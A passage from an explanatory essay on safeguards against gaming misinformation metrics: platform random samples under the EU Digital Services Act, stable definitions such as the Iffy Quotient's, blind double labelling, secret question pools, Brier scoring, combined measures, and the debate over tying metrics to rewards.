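A platform can mislead outsiders who rely on searches by cleaning up the content they are likely to search for, as Meta did in Japan. A random sample of posts, with the number of views for each, prevents this and removes the need to choose keywords. The platform already has the data, so the main difficulties are protecting users' privacy and checking who gets access.

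Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to obtain publicly accessible data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Science Feedback invoked it for SIMODS in December 2024 and again in October 2025, asking six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, but only LinkedIn supplied one. Science Feedback sees no technical justification for the refusals, since the posts were already public. No platform cooperated on non-public data, such as records of which accounts earn money from their posts.

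Platforms can now be fined for refusing researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to provide the access required by Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled their applications poorly and limited how much data they could collect.

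The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes X's plan to fix these problems as "an important step". X has six months to carry it out. But the Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The US government is also joining efforts to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. It is too early to say whether researchers will get the samples they want.

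Access to platforms' internal data follows a separate procedure under the Digital Services Act. The rules came out in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). In May 2026, officials were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

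A platform could also leave false posts out of the sample it hands over. To check, researchers could collect 5,000 false posts on their own, without telling the platform which ones. If the platform supplies a random 1% of all posts, the sample should contain about 50 of the 5,000. Chance could easily reduce that to 40, but would very rarely reduce it to 20.

### Fixed definitions and overlapping methods

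An institution can improve its score by redefining its measure. Publishing the definitions and the sampling plan before collecting data prevents this. When a definition has to change, the institution should run the old and new methods side by side for a while, which means doing some of the work twice and keeping a flawed definition in use until the overlap ends.

The University of Michigan's Iffy Quotient shows how much a change of method can matter. Resnick, Ovadya and Gilchrist (2018), in *Iffy Quotient*, designed it as an external measure of how much attention unreliable websites get on Facebook and Twitter. It takes the 5,000 links that attract the most engagement on each platform each day, and looks up each site's rating from NewsGuard or, if there is none, from Media Bias/Fact Check. In the current version,

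Iffy Quotient = engagement with links to unreliable sites / engagement with links to all rated sites.

The original version counted links instead of engagement, used only Media Bias/Fact Check, and kept unrated sites in the denominator. In 2019 the researchers switched to NewsGuard as their main source and dropped the unrated sites, and in 2023 they added the weighting by engagement. The table shows how the 2019 change affected the percentages. The original figures come from Campus Technology's *U-M Tracker Measures Reliability of News on Facebook, Twitter* (2018), and the others from University of Michigan's *U-M's Iffy Quotient shows steady drop of questionable information on social media* (2019).

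| Platform | Mid-October 2018, original method | 1 October 2018, 2019 method | 1 July 2019, 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3.6 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| Twitter | 4.4 | 11.1 | 10.9 |

The researchers recalculated the old figures using a consistent method and found that Facebook's problem had shrunk by 41% between 2018 and July 2019. If they had used the original 2018 figure, they would have concluded that it had doubled.

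EY noted that when Meta updates its methods or policies, the effects appear in the period of the update, which leaves a break in the series. In 2019, experts asked Facebook to account for changes in its rules and technology, and Facebook agreed that policy changes could move the metrics. When Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in 2025, labelling one sample under both the old and new rules would have shown how much of any change in prevalence came from the new wording.

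A weakness of the Iffy Quotient is that it rates sites rather than claims. An accurate football result on an unreliable site counts against the platform, while the *Chicago Tribune*'s vaccine headline would not. The measure also leaves out links to YouTube, TikTok and other platforms, because no single rating could describe everything on them. Resnick and colleagues accept that it overstates the amount of misinformation, but argue that the overstatement is fairly stable, so comparisons over time still work.

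That is reasonable as long as nobody is trying to lower the figure. If a regulator rewarded Facebook for a low score, the company could demote every site with a bad rating, and the same claims could spread as screenshots. Unreliable publishers already change their domain names to get a fresh start. Resnick and colleagues warn that external metrics may be especially easy to game, because designers without access to a platform's data must use weaker proxies.

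### Blind double labelling

If two people label each post without seeing each other's verdicts, an agency that wants a label changed has to persuade both of them. The labellers should also not know which platform or year a post came from, so that they can't favour one over another.

Mixing old posts into the new sample can reveal a drift in reviewers' standards. Suppose reviewers labelled 15% of last year's sample false, but label only 12% of the same posts false when they reappear this year. The reviewers have become more lenient, so a fall from 15% to 12% in the rate for new posts would not be evidence of less misinformation.

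Reviewers should also differ in their politics, since people with similar views can make the same mistakes. But requiring them to agree would discard accurate verdicts that divide people, as happens in Community Notes. If left-leaning reviewers put prevalence at 14% and right-leaning ones at 9%, it would be better to publish both figures.

The 2019 experts also suggested that Facebook compare its reviewers' judgments with users' own readings of its rules. Facebook didn't think this would be meaningful, because users often don't know or understand the rules. That objection is fair for nudity but weaker for misinformation, because whether a post misleads depends on what ordinary readers take it to mean.

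The main drawback is the labour. SIMODS samples 12,000 posts in each wave, and a second fact-checker independently labels a fifth of them. Giving the other 9,600 a second label would take another 800 hours at five minutes a post. There is good evidence that a second look matters, since reviewing the junior fact-checkers' labels raised the SIMODS estimates on all six platforms. The evidence for mixing political views is less direct and comes mainly from Community Notes, where the vaccine notes that won approval from both sides were nearly always accurate.

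### Secret questions from a large pool

Survey designers can protect a knowledge survey against drilling by drawing its questions at random from a large secret pool. If an agency teaches the public the answers to 20 questions and the survey uses those 20, the score could rise to 100%. If the survey draws from a pool of 1,000 that includes those 20, the same lesson covers an average of 2% of the test, so it adds at most about 2 points on average. A random draw also stops anyone from picking easy questions or ones a campaign has just covered.

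A survey can use hundreds of questions without asking anyone all of them. It could draw 200 from the pool and give each of 1,000 respondents a random 12, so that every question gets about 60 answers. Assuming, as before, that results vary by 20 points from question to question, using 200 questions instead of 12 reduces the margin of error due to the choice of questions from about 11 points to about 3. Individual respondents' scores are no longer comparable, but measuring public accuracy doesn't require comparing them.

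Some questions should stay the same from year to year, to check that the new ones aren't easier. The others can be published and retired after use. The evidence for using new questions comes mainly from schools, where pupils did much worse on a test their teachers hadn't prepared them for.

Writing and testing 1,000 questions is expensive, and keeping them secret prevents outsiders from objecting to a bad question before it affects the result. Nenadić and colleagues suggest letting platforms withhold details of how they identify disinformation when those details would help bad actors. Platforms would have to justify this and still show their methods to evaluators. An independent panel could inspect a question pool in the same way.

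Selecting questions at random doesn't help if the whole pool favours one political side, as Buturovic and Klein's original questions did. People with opposing views should therefore write the questions together, and the pool should contain about as many true statements as false ones.

### Asking how sure people are

Ordinary marking can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. Asking for confidence can, if people have a reason to report it honestly. A proper scoring rule gives them one, because they get the best expected score by stating their true confidence. A well-known example is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Someone gives a probability p that a statement is true, and scores

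(p − x)²,

where x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Suppose Maria is 70% sure that a statement is true. Her expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which depends on what she tells the interviewer:

| Maria's answer | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
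| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

She does best by telling the truth. In general, if her real confidence is q, her expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her answer doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If the score were the distance between p and x rather than its square, Maria's expected score would be 0.42 if she said 70% and 0.30 if she said 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

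The Brier score removes the gain from pushing people to guess. Someone with no idea scores 0.25 by saying 50%, but can expect a worse score, 0.5, from guessing with complete certainty. However, many people find percentages difficult, and respondents have no reason to care about their score unless somebody pays them. Paying them also encourages them to look up the answers. Payment should depend on each person's own score, because a prize for only the top scorer gives people a reason to exaggerate their certainty and hope to be lucky.

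No scoring rule can fix a bad choice of questions. In the invented survey for the AI-run agency, 16 of the 20 statements were false. Someone who knew only that could answer "20% likely to be true" every time and score 0.16 on average, which is better than Maria expects to do on her statement. Someone who had memorised the answers would score a perfect zero. A scoring rule can't fix a wrong answer key either. In spring 2020, a person who was 90% sure that COVID-19 was airborne would have scored a poor 0.81 against the official answer, and could have done better by reporting what the officials believed.

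### Several measures, including users' own reports

Reporting several measures together makes it harder to improve one at the expense of another. On X, for example, SIMODS found the same prevalence of misinformation in both waves. But accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation got about 4 times as much engagement per post and per follower as credible accounts in the first wave, and about 10 times as much in the second. A regulator who looked only at prevalence would have missed this change.

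Another outside measure, from Allen's *Misinformation Amplification Analysis and Tracking Dashboard*, compares the engagement on false posts with what the same accounts usually got. Before the 2022 American midterms, false posts got about 35 times the usual engagement on Twitter and about 4 times on Facebook. Allen took the posts from fact-checkers' articles, which aren't a random sample of misinformation, and notes that platforms' internal data would allow a less biased estimate. Still, the two measures both suggest that the platform gives misinformation a large advantage, and because their flaws differ, they are more convincing together than either is alone.

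Technology companies already have a sensible way to combine measures. According to Resnick and colleagues, they typically reward product managers for improving one main metric, provided that the others decline only modestly. A regulator could similarly count a fall in prevalence as progress only if people still saw about as many credible posts. Making everyone too nervous to state facts would then not count as progress. Averaging the measures into one index would remove this protection, because a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

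Having more measures also makes it easier for an institution to publicise only the favourable ones. If each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Institutions should therefore name their main measure in advance and publish the rest regardless of the results. Extra measures can also take a lot of work. The 2019 experts wanted Facebook to report the share of posts that break its rules, as well as the share of views that go to such posts. Facebook concluded that this would need an entirely new labelling effort, because its samples favour posts that many people see.

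Surveys of users' experience, like Instagram's in 2021, prevent a platform from improving its results by defining violations narrowly, because they also cover content that breaks no rule. But users can't report a falsehood they still believe, so these surveys are better for measuring scams, which victims usually discover eventually, than false claims about vaccines. They also require thousands of interviews, ideally conducted by someone other than the platform.

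### Monitoring or rewarding

Some critics think measures should not be tied to rewards at all. The historian Jerry Muller argued in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018) that measurement is most useful when professionals use it to find problems, and most harmful when pay, punishment or reputation depends on it. On this view, a government should monitor public accuracy but not reward anyone for raising it. The inflated test scores in Texas and the hospital trolleys relabelled as "beds" support his argument.

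Others worry more about institutions that publish nothing. Resnick and colleagues argue that without a shared metric, critics judge platforms by "gotcha" anecdotes, and a platform can never show that it is doing well. They add that the public has reason to be sceptical if Facebook defines the metric, measures it without an audit and chooses whether to report it. During the pandemic, for example, Facebook replied to the White House with a count of removals. Beyond publication, Science Feedback wants the Commission to use the SIMODS indicators as formal benchmarks for compliance.

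The two sides partly have different cases in mind. Muller's warning is most convincing when the stakes are high, the institution controls the measure and nobody independent checks it. The case for publication is strongest when an outsider does the measuring and a bad figure leads to questions instead of an automatic penalty. The remaining disagreement is about cases where the stakes are high but the measure is independent, which is the situation the Commission would face if it followed Science Feedback's advice.

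An audit measure can make higher stakes safer, but only up to a point. If gaming is worth €10 million to a company and an audit would catch it one time in five, the penalty must exceed €50 million to make gaming unprofitable. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is €6 billion. The company could justify spending a lot on relabelling to avoid even a small part of that fine, so the audit would have to be very good at catching it.

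The SIMODS figures are good enough to publish and to help regulators decide which platforms to investigate, but they don't yet seem good enough to determine a fine. Science Feedback calls its indicators mature, but the estimates still depend heavily on the choice of keywords. For now, it makes more sense to fine platforms that withhold random samples. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a platform has provided a sample, and better samples would remove much of the uncertainty that comes from choosing keywords.
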